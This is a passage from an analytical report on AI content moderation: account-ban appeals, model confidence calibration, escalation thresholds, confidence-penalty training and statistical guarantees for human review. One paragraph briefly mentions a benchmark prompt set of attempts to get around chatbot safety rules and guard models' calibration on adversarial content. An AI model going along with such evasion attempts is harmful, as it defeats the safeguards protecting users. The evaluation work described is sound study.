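The refusal came within a few minutes, which is better evidence of automation, but it isn't proof either. According to research Huang cites, ordinary moderators spend about 10 to 30 seconds on an item, so a person could have rejected the appeal that quickly. Whether a person or software decided, a few minutes left little time to ask Ault for evidence or investigate her account.

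Camille Hanson waited longer for a decision. She and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers until March, when Meta alleged fraud and deception and flagged the accounts for deletion. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. A person could have reviewed the appeal in that week, but an automated appeal can also wait in a queue. The couple run the business from Portugal, so Article 20 should apply to their complaint, and EU law should also let them take the dispute to an outside body.

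Meta told the New York Times that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the newer models, but Meta did not say in that reply who decided the appeals. Constantin and 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) both summarise the newspaper's report and describe AI as handling appeals too. That contradicts Meta only if "handling" includes making the final decision.

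More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to have humans review appeals. Its organiser, People Over Platforms, also offers account recovery services, so it has an interest in the dispute.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments about account bans, many from users who believed that no human had been involved even in their appeal. Some said their appeals were refused within moments, but the Board called this evidence anecdotal. In the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Levi Beers alleged that Meta had disabled a Facebook account in January "without meaningful human review". Users can see the timing and wording of a decision, but not who reviewed the appeal. Meta could settle the question by publishing, for a random sample of appeals, whether a person examined each case, for how long, and how often reviewers reversed the ban.

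### Learning from a second reviewer

*Reviewing the Reviewer*, by researchers at Purdue University and Amazon, describes a system for dealing with missing facts. It handles marketplace sellers' appeals that a first human reviewer has rejected, and is meant to reach the decision a second, more thorough reviewer would make.

The system starts with old cases, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort both reviewers' notes into evidence, checks, conclusions and decisions. If the second reviewer overturned the first, the system links the first reviewer's conclusion to the one that replaced it. For example, it might link "supplier not verified" to a later check that matched the invoice with a supplier registry. The system uses only checks that reviewers recorded, which makes it harder for the model to invent one. It learns by building a searchable store of corrected cases, without any retraining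 of the model.

When a new appeal arrives, the system finds 20 similar cases and narrows them to the five most relevant. It identifies which checks resolved those disputes, adapts them to the new case and searches the file for evidence to support each one. If it finds none for an essential check, it requests the missing item, such as the original purchase invoice. Less important gaps don't prevent approval.

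The paper describes a test set of 27 appeals. The last column below gives the counts that best fit its percentages.

| Method | Agreement with second reviewer | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
| Model that must ground its checks and can request information | 87.5% | 21 of 24 |
| Model shown similar past cases as ordinary text | 63.0% | 17 of 27 |
| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 |

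No whole number of correct answers out of 27 gives 95.8%, so the researchers may not have tested every method on the same cases. The full system beat the second method by only about two appeals. Adding past cases as ordinary text appeared to hurt performance, but three extra test cases could explain the entire drop. The model alone also had to approve or reject each appeal, while the second method and the full system got credit for requesting information when the human had relied on tools outside the file.

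The live results are more informative. From 17 January 2026, the system processed 136 appeals over four weeks and agreed with the second reviewer on 132, or 97.1%. (The paper also gives 96.3%, which would be 131.) Its published precision and recall imply the following breakdown:

| System's answer | Cases | Second reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 47 | 47 |
| Reject | 85 | 84 |
| Request more information | 4 | 1 |

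The researchers attribute the disagreements to checks that only humans could make. That may explain the three unnecessary requests, but in the remaining case the system rejected a seller whom the human approved, when it should have asked for more information. With only 47 approvals, a perfect record is still compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

The test data also came from a narrow selection of appeals. All had already failed once, and second reviewers approved 70% of them, compared with only 35% of live cases.

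The method suits disputes that a document or record can settle, which excludes questions such as whether a joke is hateful. In one appeal over an expired food product, the seller won after three rounds and 107 days, during which reviewers checked the inventory, the warehouse and the supplier. A platform could similarly check login records when someone claims that hackers took over an account.

### Making the second decision more independent

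Giving the reviewer new evidence probably makes an appeal more independent of the first decision than using a new model does. The reviewer should have the user's written reasons and, where relevant, the surrounding conversation or the account's login history. The platform should check factual claims first, because many models accept false ones. The Oversight Board recommends letting users explain their appeal in writing and suggests labels such as "it's satire" to point reviewers to possible exceptions.

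Using a different model for appeals helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A platform can measure this by collecting the first model's decisions that experts have found wrong and checking how many the second model also gets wrong. If people review the appeals, the platform can hide the first model's verdict until they have formed their own view, which should reduce automation bias.

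Human review matters most for account bans. EFF wants people to decide every appeal, while Griffin and Stallman would generally guarantee a human reviewer only to users who lose their accounts. The Board asks for human review to be prioritized in borderline cases and considers it especially important for bans that follow a single alleged violation.

One compromise is to let a model grant appeals but not reject them. In the marketplace trial, that would have settled 47 of the 136 appeals and left 89 for people. On a social network, though, restoring a post can harm the person who reported it, so that person would need a way to get a human review too.

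## Does the model's confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?

If a platform can have people review only some reports, the model's confidence is the obvious signal for choosing which ones. If most mistakes come with low confidence, people can review the low-confidence decisions and leave the rest to the model. But this would miss any mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Calibration and ranking

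A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that decisions given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group decisions by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model decides 1,000 reports:

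| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. This model is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in every group.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help reviewers find its mistakes. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every decision 80% confidence has an ECE of 0, but reviewers can't use its confidence to tell which decisions are more likely to be wrong. They can do that only if right decisions tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC can also measure this, as the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the model in the table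 and 0.5 for the model that always gives 80% confidence.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. If software replaced 95% with 90%, 80% with 70% and 60% with 50% in the table, the ECE would fall to 0. But the same 200 decisions would be wrong and the order of confidence wouldn't change, so AUROC would still be 0.71. Hu made a similar correction to six open models, all overconfident. It cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision or the order in which people would review them.

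Two of those models had almost identical ECEs before the correction, 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B. Hu then set aside the least confident half of each model's decisions, as if sending them to human review. Qwen's error rate on the remaining half was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all its decisions. OLMo's was 24.7%, compared with 32.2%. A platform that chose between them by ECE would have missed this difference.

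An overall ECE can also obscure which users the overconfidence affects. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so its confidence was far more misleading when the reported user had done nothing wrong.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one in the prompt. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, asked 19 language models for a confidence from 0 to 100 as they labelled texts for features such as misinformation, humour and political ideology. Across the 15 main tasks, the median expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Three Claude models were better calibrated than the decision model Jev (0.157), which returns a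 confidence score with every answer. The long-standing finding that confidence stated in words is unreliable no longer holds for every model. Some models don't always give a number, though, and DeepSeek V3.2 gave none for 55% of the items.

Software can also read confidence from the model's output probabilities. Before a model writes "yes" or "no", it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In Hu's tests of six models, these probabilities were always better than stated confidence at ranking mistakes below correct answers, although stated confidence always had the lower calibration error (ECE). Platforms that rent a model often can't use these probabilities because many commercial services hide them. None of the 19 services that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable probabilities.

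A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Hu collected five answers per item, and agreement among them was generally the weakest predictor of mistakes. When a model repeats the same mistake, as with the misread song lyric, its answers still agree.

To avoid this, a platform can give each copy of the model different instructions, such as telling one to prioritise free expression and another to prioritise protection from harassment. If the copies reach different decisions, the outcome depends on the point of view. The platform pays for a full run of every copy.

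Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combined several signals by training a small second model to predict when the first was wrong. On English texts, it predicted GPT-4o-mini's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best measure based on token probabilities alone. On the short videos from the earlier Zefr comparison, combining signals also helped predict GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, but it lowered the AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's mistakes from 0.75 to 0.68.

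Bachar and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason step by step raised its confidence and worsened its calibration. This matters for systems like the one in Meta's experiments, where the model writes out its reasoning before the software extracts a probability. Writing an argument for one answer may raise the probability the model assigns to that answer, even if the argument is bad. But reasoning doesn't always worsen calibration. In Hu's tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary version.

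### A cheap model and 142,658 comments

In the largest of these tests on moderation, an October 2026 audit titled *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran an unnamed commercial decision model on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. That share shows how much the raters disagreed. Disagreement is greatest when the share is 50% and very low when it is 2%. Yadav deliberately included many disputed comments, and added a random sample of nearly 25,000 to represent ordinary traffic.

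In a study that cost $3.80 in total, the model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. It separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a simple list of toxic words and 0.91 for a basic classifier trained on the same dataset.

The model's probabilities were far too high. Its expected calibration error, measured against the share of raters who called each comment toxic, was 0.25 overall and 0.33 on ordinary traffic. When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. Recalibration reduced the error on ordinary traffic to 0.13.

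Yadav also compared the model with 14 frontier models, the most capable and expensive general systems. Their AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 and their ECE from 0.05 to 0.19. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest scores on each measure and one other model.

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.905 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.892 | 0.132 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.879 | 0.189 |
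| Grok 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.128 |
| Cheap decision model | 0.829 | 0.155 |

The decision model cost roughly 20 to 300 times less, and only GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly more accurate. But the comparison used just 56 comments, few enough that a test can easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that the decision model is as accurate as the other 13. Even Sol's advantage could be as small as 0.002 or as large as 0.161. The calibration figures are also rough, and they compare probabilities that the frontier models gave in words with ones the decision model returned directly. The decision model's ECE was 0.155 on the 56 comments and 0.25 on the full set, which suggests how much the choice of comments matters.

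### Disputed comments and costly decisions

Yadav treated a probability near 50% as low confidence and one near 0% or 100% as high confidence. On the full set, low confidence was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most (AUROC 0.46). The model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a comment that sarcastically thanked someone for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters called the comment toxic.

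The model also answered six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Its average uncertainty across those six answers identified disputed comments much better, with an AUROC of 0.75. On a hate speech dataset, the same method did little better than chance (0.52), probably because the narrower questions no longer matched what people disagreed about. For specialist toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API, it did worse than the classifiers' ordinary confidence, which already tracked disagreement well.

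Ordinary confidence, though, was the better guide for reducing serious mistakes. Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 units to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to asking a person. If a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected penalty of 5*p* and removing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*.

| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saving from asking a person |
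|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | none |
| 17% (one in six) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | none |

Human review reduces losses most on comments that about one in six raters calls toxic, because both automatic actions risk large losses. It doesn't reduce losses on a comment that splits raters evenly, because removing that comment causes no more loss than asking a person.

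The model's confidence happened to identify the right comments to escalate because the model overestimated toxicity. When it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the one-in-six point where expected loss is high. After Yadav recalibrated the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest 50% did slightly worse than escalating at random, while escalating those nearest one in six did as well as using the original confidence. A platform with calibrated probabilities can therefore calculate expected loss directly instead of relying on a lucky error.

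The advantage was also modest. Yadav scored each method by its average penalty across different amounts of human review, where lower is better. Random escalation scored 0.546, the model's confidence 0.504 and a perfect ranking 0.417, so confidence achieved about a third of the possible reduction. It beat the six-question method under 12 of the 15 sets of penalties tested, but lost when missing a toxic comment was treated as only twice as bad as removing a harmless one.

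These costs are value judgments. A platform that considers a missed violation five times as bad as a wrongful removal will automatically remove evenly disputed comments, including some satire and reclaimed slurs. If it wants people to judge those comments because they are contested, it should look for disagreement, even though doing so doesn't minimise the cost in Yadav's model.

### Five instructed perspectives

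*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), another study from October 2026, looks for disputed posts by examining how copies of a model disagree. It gave each of five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. Software then measured how similar the five explanations were. The study counted the copies as agreeing if at least four made the same decision.

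This produces four categories. The study tested them on 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. The last column shows how widely those ratings varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanations | Decisions | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

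People disagreed most about posts where the copies gave similar explanations but split on the decision. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that this pattern may indicate a conflict of values.

They then tested how well each method identified the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement:

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled items | 0.73 | 0.56 |
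| Difference between explanations alone | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Variety of meanings in ten repeated answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Split between the five decisions | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Agreement across ten repeated answers | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The categories clearly beat stated confidence and nearly matched the trained classifier on AUROC. They needed no labelled disagreement for training, although the researchers used 200 labelled items to set a threshold. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M3. When all five copies had the same instructions, the categories lost their advantage over comparing explanations, so the different perspectives mattered more than the extra runs.

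The method would be hard to turn into a simple rule for choosing which posts people review. The copies split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every split decision to a person would automate less than a quarter of the work. Sending only the 127 posts with similar explanations would miss at least half of the roughly 250 most disputed ones. When the copies' decisions matched, people disagreed more on average about posts with similar explanations, which look safest to automate, than about posts with different explanations. The group with similar explanations had only 41 posts, so its average is uncertain.

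The study also predicts human disagreement rather than model error. A model can be wrong about a post that every annotator agrees on, and a post that divides annotators may have no single right answer. Nobody has yet tested whether professional moderators make better decisions when the method is used to choose their cases.

### Three reasons for doubt

One post in the study began, "These people have completely lost touch with reality." Copies of the model instructed to prevent harm and uphold community norms recommended removing it, while those instructed to protect free expression and apply the law recommended keeping it. People also disagreed strongly about the post. A low confidence score for it could have three different causes, each requiring a different remedy.

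The model may be unsure because facts are missing. The post doesn't identify "these people", who could be a religious minority or the managers of a football club. A better model could remove this kind of doubt only if the answer were in the post or were something the model could have learned, such as the meaning of the juice-box emoji. If the answer is in an earlier conversation, the platform has to supply that conversation.

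The policy may be unclear. If "these people" are supporters of a political party, the rules may not specify whether hate-speech protection covers them. A better model might guess what the policy team would decide, but the team has to settle the question. Asking more reviewers to judge the post would mostly produce more guesses.

People may also disagree about values even when the facts and the policy are clear. Some will care more about protecting a group from contempt, and others about leaving room for angry political speech. Improving the model cannot remove this conflict. The platform can choose a side and write it into the rules, which makes decisions predictable, but people will still disagree about whether those decisions are right.

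Bachar and colleagues tried to separate the first two causes by letting a model answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the policy. These answers are more useful than a single score, but on the video test models gave them in fewer than 5% of cases and were wrong in about 10% to 20%, so at least half of the mistakes came without either warning.

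Researchers often call doubt "epistemic" if more knowledge could remove it and "aleatoric" if it would remain. These labels are a poor guide in moderation because the studies use them differently. Bachar and colleagues call missing evidence aleatoric, while Wawer and Chudziak describe doubt that better context could resolve as epistemic. A more practical question is whether the platform needs a better model, more evidence, a clearer rule or a decision about values.

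### Dialects, new topics and misleading content

The direct evidence on dialects is encouraging but very limited. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's calibration to be worse on a task involving Indian English, but its ECE was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other short-text tasks. The next-best model on the dialect task had an ECE of 0.181. However, the task was to identify grammatical features of the dialect in 266 texts, not to judge whether the texts were harmful, and Hu's moderation benchmark has no separate results for dialects. It is still unknown whether a model that wrongly flags a post in African American English also gives a low confidence score.

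*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open decision models in 14 languages. Outside English, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy did. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted decisions in English gave 90% in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

A model's confidence can also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on multiple-choice exam questions. Across seven open models, the AUROC for using confidence to separate right from wrong answers was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left that share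 essentially unchanged.

Some of the gap may exist because the questions were harder for the models in those languages. Confidence also ranked mistakes badly on the hardest English questions, and even a perfect ranking would have let the models answer only 51% of the African-language questions. Either way, a platform would have to send far more cases in those languages to people or accept more mistakes. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the test wasn't about moderation, so the exact shares probably won't carry over.

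A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy on new topics. In a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but was right on only 38% of those. At the same level of confidence, it was right 98% of the time about figurative language and 61% of the time when predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

Mazzoni and Failla found similar variation within moderation. They measured accuracy on the decisions to which Jev and Laya gave at least 80% confidence:

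| Test | Model | Accuracy on all decisions | Share with at least 80% confidence | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | Jev | 87% | 72% | 94% |
| Offensive posts from Twitter and Gab | Jev | 66% | 48% | 75% |
| Reddit community rules | Jev | 54% | 41% | 68% |
| Bluesky posts | Laya | 66% | 19% | 63% |

Decisions at the same confidence level were 94% accurate on Bluesky posts but only 68% accurate on Reddit rules. Laya was slightly less accurate on its high-confidence Bluesky decisions than on its Bluesky decisions overall. A platform therefore needs correctly labelled cases for each policy and language before it relies on a confidence score there, and new cases when a new kind of abuse appears.

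Evidence is mixed on adversarial content, which people write to fool safety filters. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that language models built as safety filters were overconfident and badly calibrated on such content. One of the seven prompt sets in Hu's benchmark contains many attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The six general models had an average ECE of 0.19 on that set, slightly below their average of 0.21 across all seven. The studies tested different models and attacks, so the newer result doesn't disprove the older one.

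Neither study tested the kind of false claim that led models to approve requests in the earlier refund and insurance experiments. If a model treats an imaginary receipt as real, its confidence may well rise because the evidence no longer seems to be missing. A platform could test this by adding false claims to reports whose correct outcome it knows, then checking whether the model's confidence falls when its decision becomes wrong.

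## Can models be trained to escalate the right cases to humans?

A platform that has a usable probability for each report still has to decide which cases to send to a reviewer. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is compared with the resources a human review takes.

### The cost of leaving, removing or asking

Let *p* be the chance that a reported post breaks the rules. If leaving up a violation costs *C_fn* and removing a harmless post costs *C_fp*, then leaving the post has an expected cost of *C_fn* × *p*, and removing it has an expected cost of *C_fp* × (1 − *p*). A human review costs *C_h*, assuming for now that reviewers are always right. The cheapest choice is to:

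- leave the post up if *p* < *C_h* / *C_fn*
- remove it if *p* > 1 − *C_h* / *C_fp*
- escalate it if *p* is in between.

Suppose a platform assigns a loss of 5 to a missed violation, 10 to a wrongful removal and 1 to a human review. To minimize its expected loss, it should leave up posts whose probability of being a violation is below 0.2, remove those above 0.9 and escalate the rest.

| Chance of a violation | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
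|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1 | Leave |
| 30% | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1 | Escalate |
| 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | Escalate |
| 85% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 95% | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1 | Remove |

Review reduces expected loss the most when a post has a 67% chance of breaking the rules, where both automatic choices have an expected loss of 3.3. If the loss from a review were higher than that, no case would be worth escalating. A rule such as "escalate whenever the model is less than 80% sure" would be wrong here because the range for escalation isn't centred on 50%. The rule would automatically remove a post with an 85% chance of breaking the rules, although a review would have a lower expected loss.

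With the penalties in Yadav's study (5, 1 and 0.5), the same formulas give limits of 0.1 and 0.5. A platform using those penalties would automatically remove many posts that the platform described above would send to a person. The choice of penalties can also determine which model looks best. When 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms carry the same penalty, OLMo-2-7B has a lower total penalty than Qwen2.5-32B at the error rates Hu measured, even though OLMo misses 54% of harmful items. If the penalty for a miss is ten times that for a false alarm, Qwen has the lower total.

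The rule also needs an accurate *p*. If a model estimates a 95% chance that a post breaks the rules when the true chance is 70%, the platform removes the post at an expected cost of 3 instead of sending it for review at a cost of 1.

### Training a model to give honest confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by expressing doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer, then subtracted from its score the squared gap between *q* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 20% confidence loses 0.04.

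A short proof shows why honesty pays. Suppose an answer has a true chance *r* of being right. The expected penalty is

*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The model can't change the second term by changing its confidence. The first term is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *r*. The model therefore loses least when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

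With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *r* − *r*(1 − *r*) = *r*², which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 factual questions. For many of the questions, they first removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares their method with ordinary training, both alone and combined with a separate model that predicts errors. The last two columns show averages across six other sets of questions.

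| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC for finding errors | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus error predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| With confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC matters most for escalation. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and recalibrating the scores afterwards could not have fixed that. The penalty made confidence more useful, including on unfamiliar questions, but a calibration error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

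A platform would have to accept longer answers to get this improvement, since the model averaged 249 tokens on the familiar questions, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the written discussion of its doubts, the model averaged 113 tokens, with a calibration error of 0.09. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

Damani and colleagues tested the penalty only on question answering and maths, not on moderation. Meta's researchers have already trained moderation models with reinforcement learning, so adding the penalty should be technically simple. Deciding what counts as the right answer is harder. If 60% of qualified people would call a post hateful and each training label comes from one of them at random, the penalty trains the model to say "hateful" with 60% confidence. If the label is always the majority's view, the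 penalty pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, so it no longer shows that people disagree about the post.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward a model for declining to decide. Suppose a right decision earns 0 points, a missed violation loses 5, a wrongful removal loses 10 and an escalation loses 1. A model that maximised its expected score would then follow the escalation rule above without stating a probability.

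Standard training discourages escalation because it gives a refusal to answer the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which language models struggled to recognise when they shouldn't answer. Further training in reasoning often made them worse at this. The benchmark tests models on unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how well a model trained to abstain would moderate.

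Abstention training also builds into the model how the platform weighs errors against human review. If the platform loses half its reviewers or decides that wrongful removals are worse than it had thought, it may have to retrain the model. If the model gives calibrated probabilities instead, the platform can change its thresholds without retraining.

### Training a second model to predict mistakes

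The most detailed test on moderation is the January 2026 study by Bachar and colleagues, whose small second model predicts the first one's mistakes. The first model stays unchanged, and the system works in four steps:

1. A language model judges whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. It answers yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and states its confidence as a number and as a level from very low to very high.
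2. Software extracts signals from the output. These include the probability of the chosen answer, its lead over the next most likely one, how widely the probability is spread across the top five, the stated confidence and whether the answer was inconclusive.
3. A ridge regression, which gives each signal a weight and keeps the weights small, estimates the chance that the decision is right. It learns the weights from decisions already known to be right or wrong.
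4. If that chance is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The researchers chose the threshold on separate cases to minimise cost.

All these signals come from the first model's output, and the second model doesn't receive the post, so it can't learn, for example, that the first model tends to misread reclaimed slurs. If the first model makes such a mistake with high confidence, the second model can't distinguish it from a correct decision.

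The study used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, along with the 1,500 videos from the earlier Zefr comparison. The researchers compared their predictor with three simple signals: the top answer's probability, its lead over the next answer, and the spread of probability across the answers. The table shows the cheapest of the three signals for each model.

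| First model and content | Cost if nothing is escalated | Best simple signal | Second model | Reviews, simple signal | Reviews, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | $127 | $132 | $38 | 331 | 148 |
| GPT-4o, text | $127 | $74 | $51 | 275 | 151 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | $127 | $122 | $77 | 315 | 227 |
| GPT-4o-mini, video | $42 | $37 | $22 | 107 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, video | $42 | $80 | $45 | 162 | 64 |

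On text, the second model had the lowest cost for all seven language models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, every simple signal had a higher cost than never escalating, because each sent so many correct decisions to reviewers. On video, the second model beat the best simple signal for six of nine language models, but for two of the nine it had a higher cost than never escalating.

#### What the dollar figures leave out

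The $38 isn't a bill that a platform would actually pay. If a mistake costs *E* and a review costs *R*, the study's formula is

cost = *E* × (missed mistakes) + (*R* − *E*) × (caught mistakes) + *R* × (unnecessary reviews).

Catching a mistake already avoids the charge for missing it. The formula then subtracts *E* again, so it counts the benefit twice.

The published figures imply that the second model caught about 100 of GPT-4o-mini's 150 mistakes on text. The best simple signal caught roughly as many but needed more than twice as many reviews. Counting only reviews and missed mistakes, the total cost is about $120 with the second model, more than $200 with the simple signal, and $127 with no escalation. The second model clearly used reviewers' time better than the simple signal, but it saved little money compared with never escalating.

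It was small because the researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake, so a review reduced the total cost only if the model's decision had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The second model was wrong in about two-thirds of the cases it escalated, barely above that threshold. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, the same escalations would cut the total cost by more than half.

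The study estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when unhappy customers leave. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, which serves advertisers, so this is a natural measure for them. But it doesn't include the harm to someone who loses an account or receives a threat, and it gives false positives and false negatives the same cost.

The results also depend on the share of mistakes in the test sets. The researchers removed many correct decisions so that 150 of about 900 text decisions and 45 of about 300 video decisions were mistakes. If a model instead made 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the second model, at the same rates of detection and false alarms, would catch about 330 of them but also escalate about 610 correct decisions. Only about a third of the escalated cases would then be mistakes, too few to justify the reviews at the study's prices.

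The language models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3. For most of them, removing the signals based on token probabilities worsened the predictor's performance on text more than removing any other signals, so a platform without access to those probabilities would have to rely on weaker signals.

### Guarantees that the model will agree with people

The thresholds so far are estimates, and a threshold that works on a few hundred test cases may do worse on the next few thousand. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The platform sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority on the cases the model decides. The method then meets that target with a chosen probability, which was also 90% in the paper's experiments.

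The method starts with a set of cases that people have already judged. Software first takes only the model's most confident decisions and counts how often the model disagreed with people. From that count, it calculates a cautious upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is below 10%, the software lowers the confidence threshold slightly and tests again, stopping at the first failure. With 100 cases above the threshold, five disagreements would pass but six would not, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer fairly often by luck.

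The experiments used a chain of models. A cheap model judged each case first. If its confidence was low, the case went to stronger models, and if the strongest model's confidence was also low, the system made no decision. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues showed a model examples of how different people had judged earlier cases, then checked whether its answers agreed with each other when it imitated each person.

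In a test of which summary people would prefer, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met its 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. With GPT-4, picking the threshold that had reached 90% in the sample decided a similar share of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice, but the system left 44% of cases undecided. Jung and colleagues didn't test moderation, where the undecided share could be higher or lower.

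#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the judged ones. An election, a new slang term, a false-report campaign or an update to the model would break that assumption. Jung and colleagues tested one change by using answers written by different chatbots, and the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes, including new topics and missing answer options. They used small models to classify news, bank customers' questions and other texts. Even their best method exceeded a 10% error target in three to five of 27 tests. They note that no method can guarantee meeting such a target under a previously unseen change.

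The guarantee is also an average, so a model can meet it while doing badly in one language. A separate guarantee for each language would reveal the problem but require hundreds of judged cases per language. Because the method treats the majority's view as correct, it can certify a model that repeats the majority's misreading of a minority dialect. *CS-WCP* (2026), which proposes a related guarantee for changing traffic, warns that such statistics don't show whether a model is unbiased or suitable for deciding alone.

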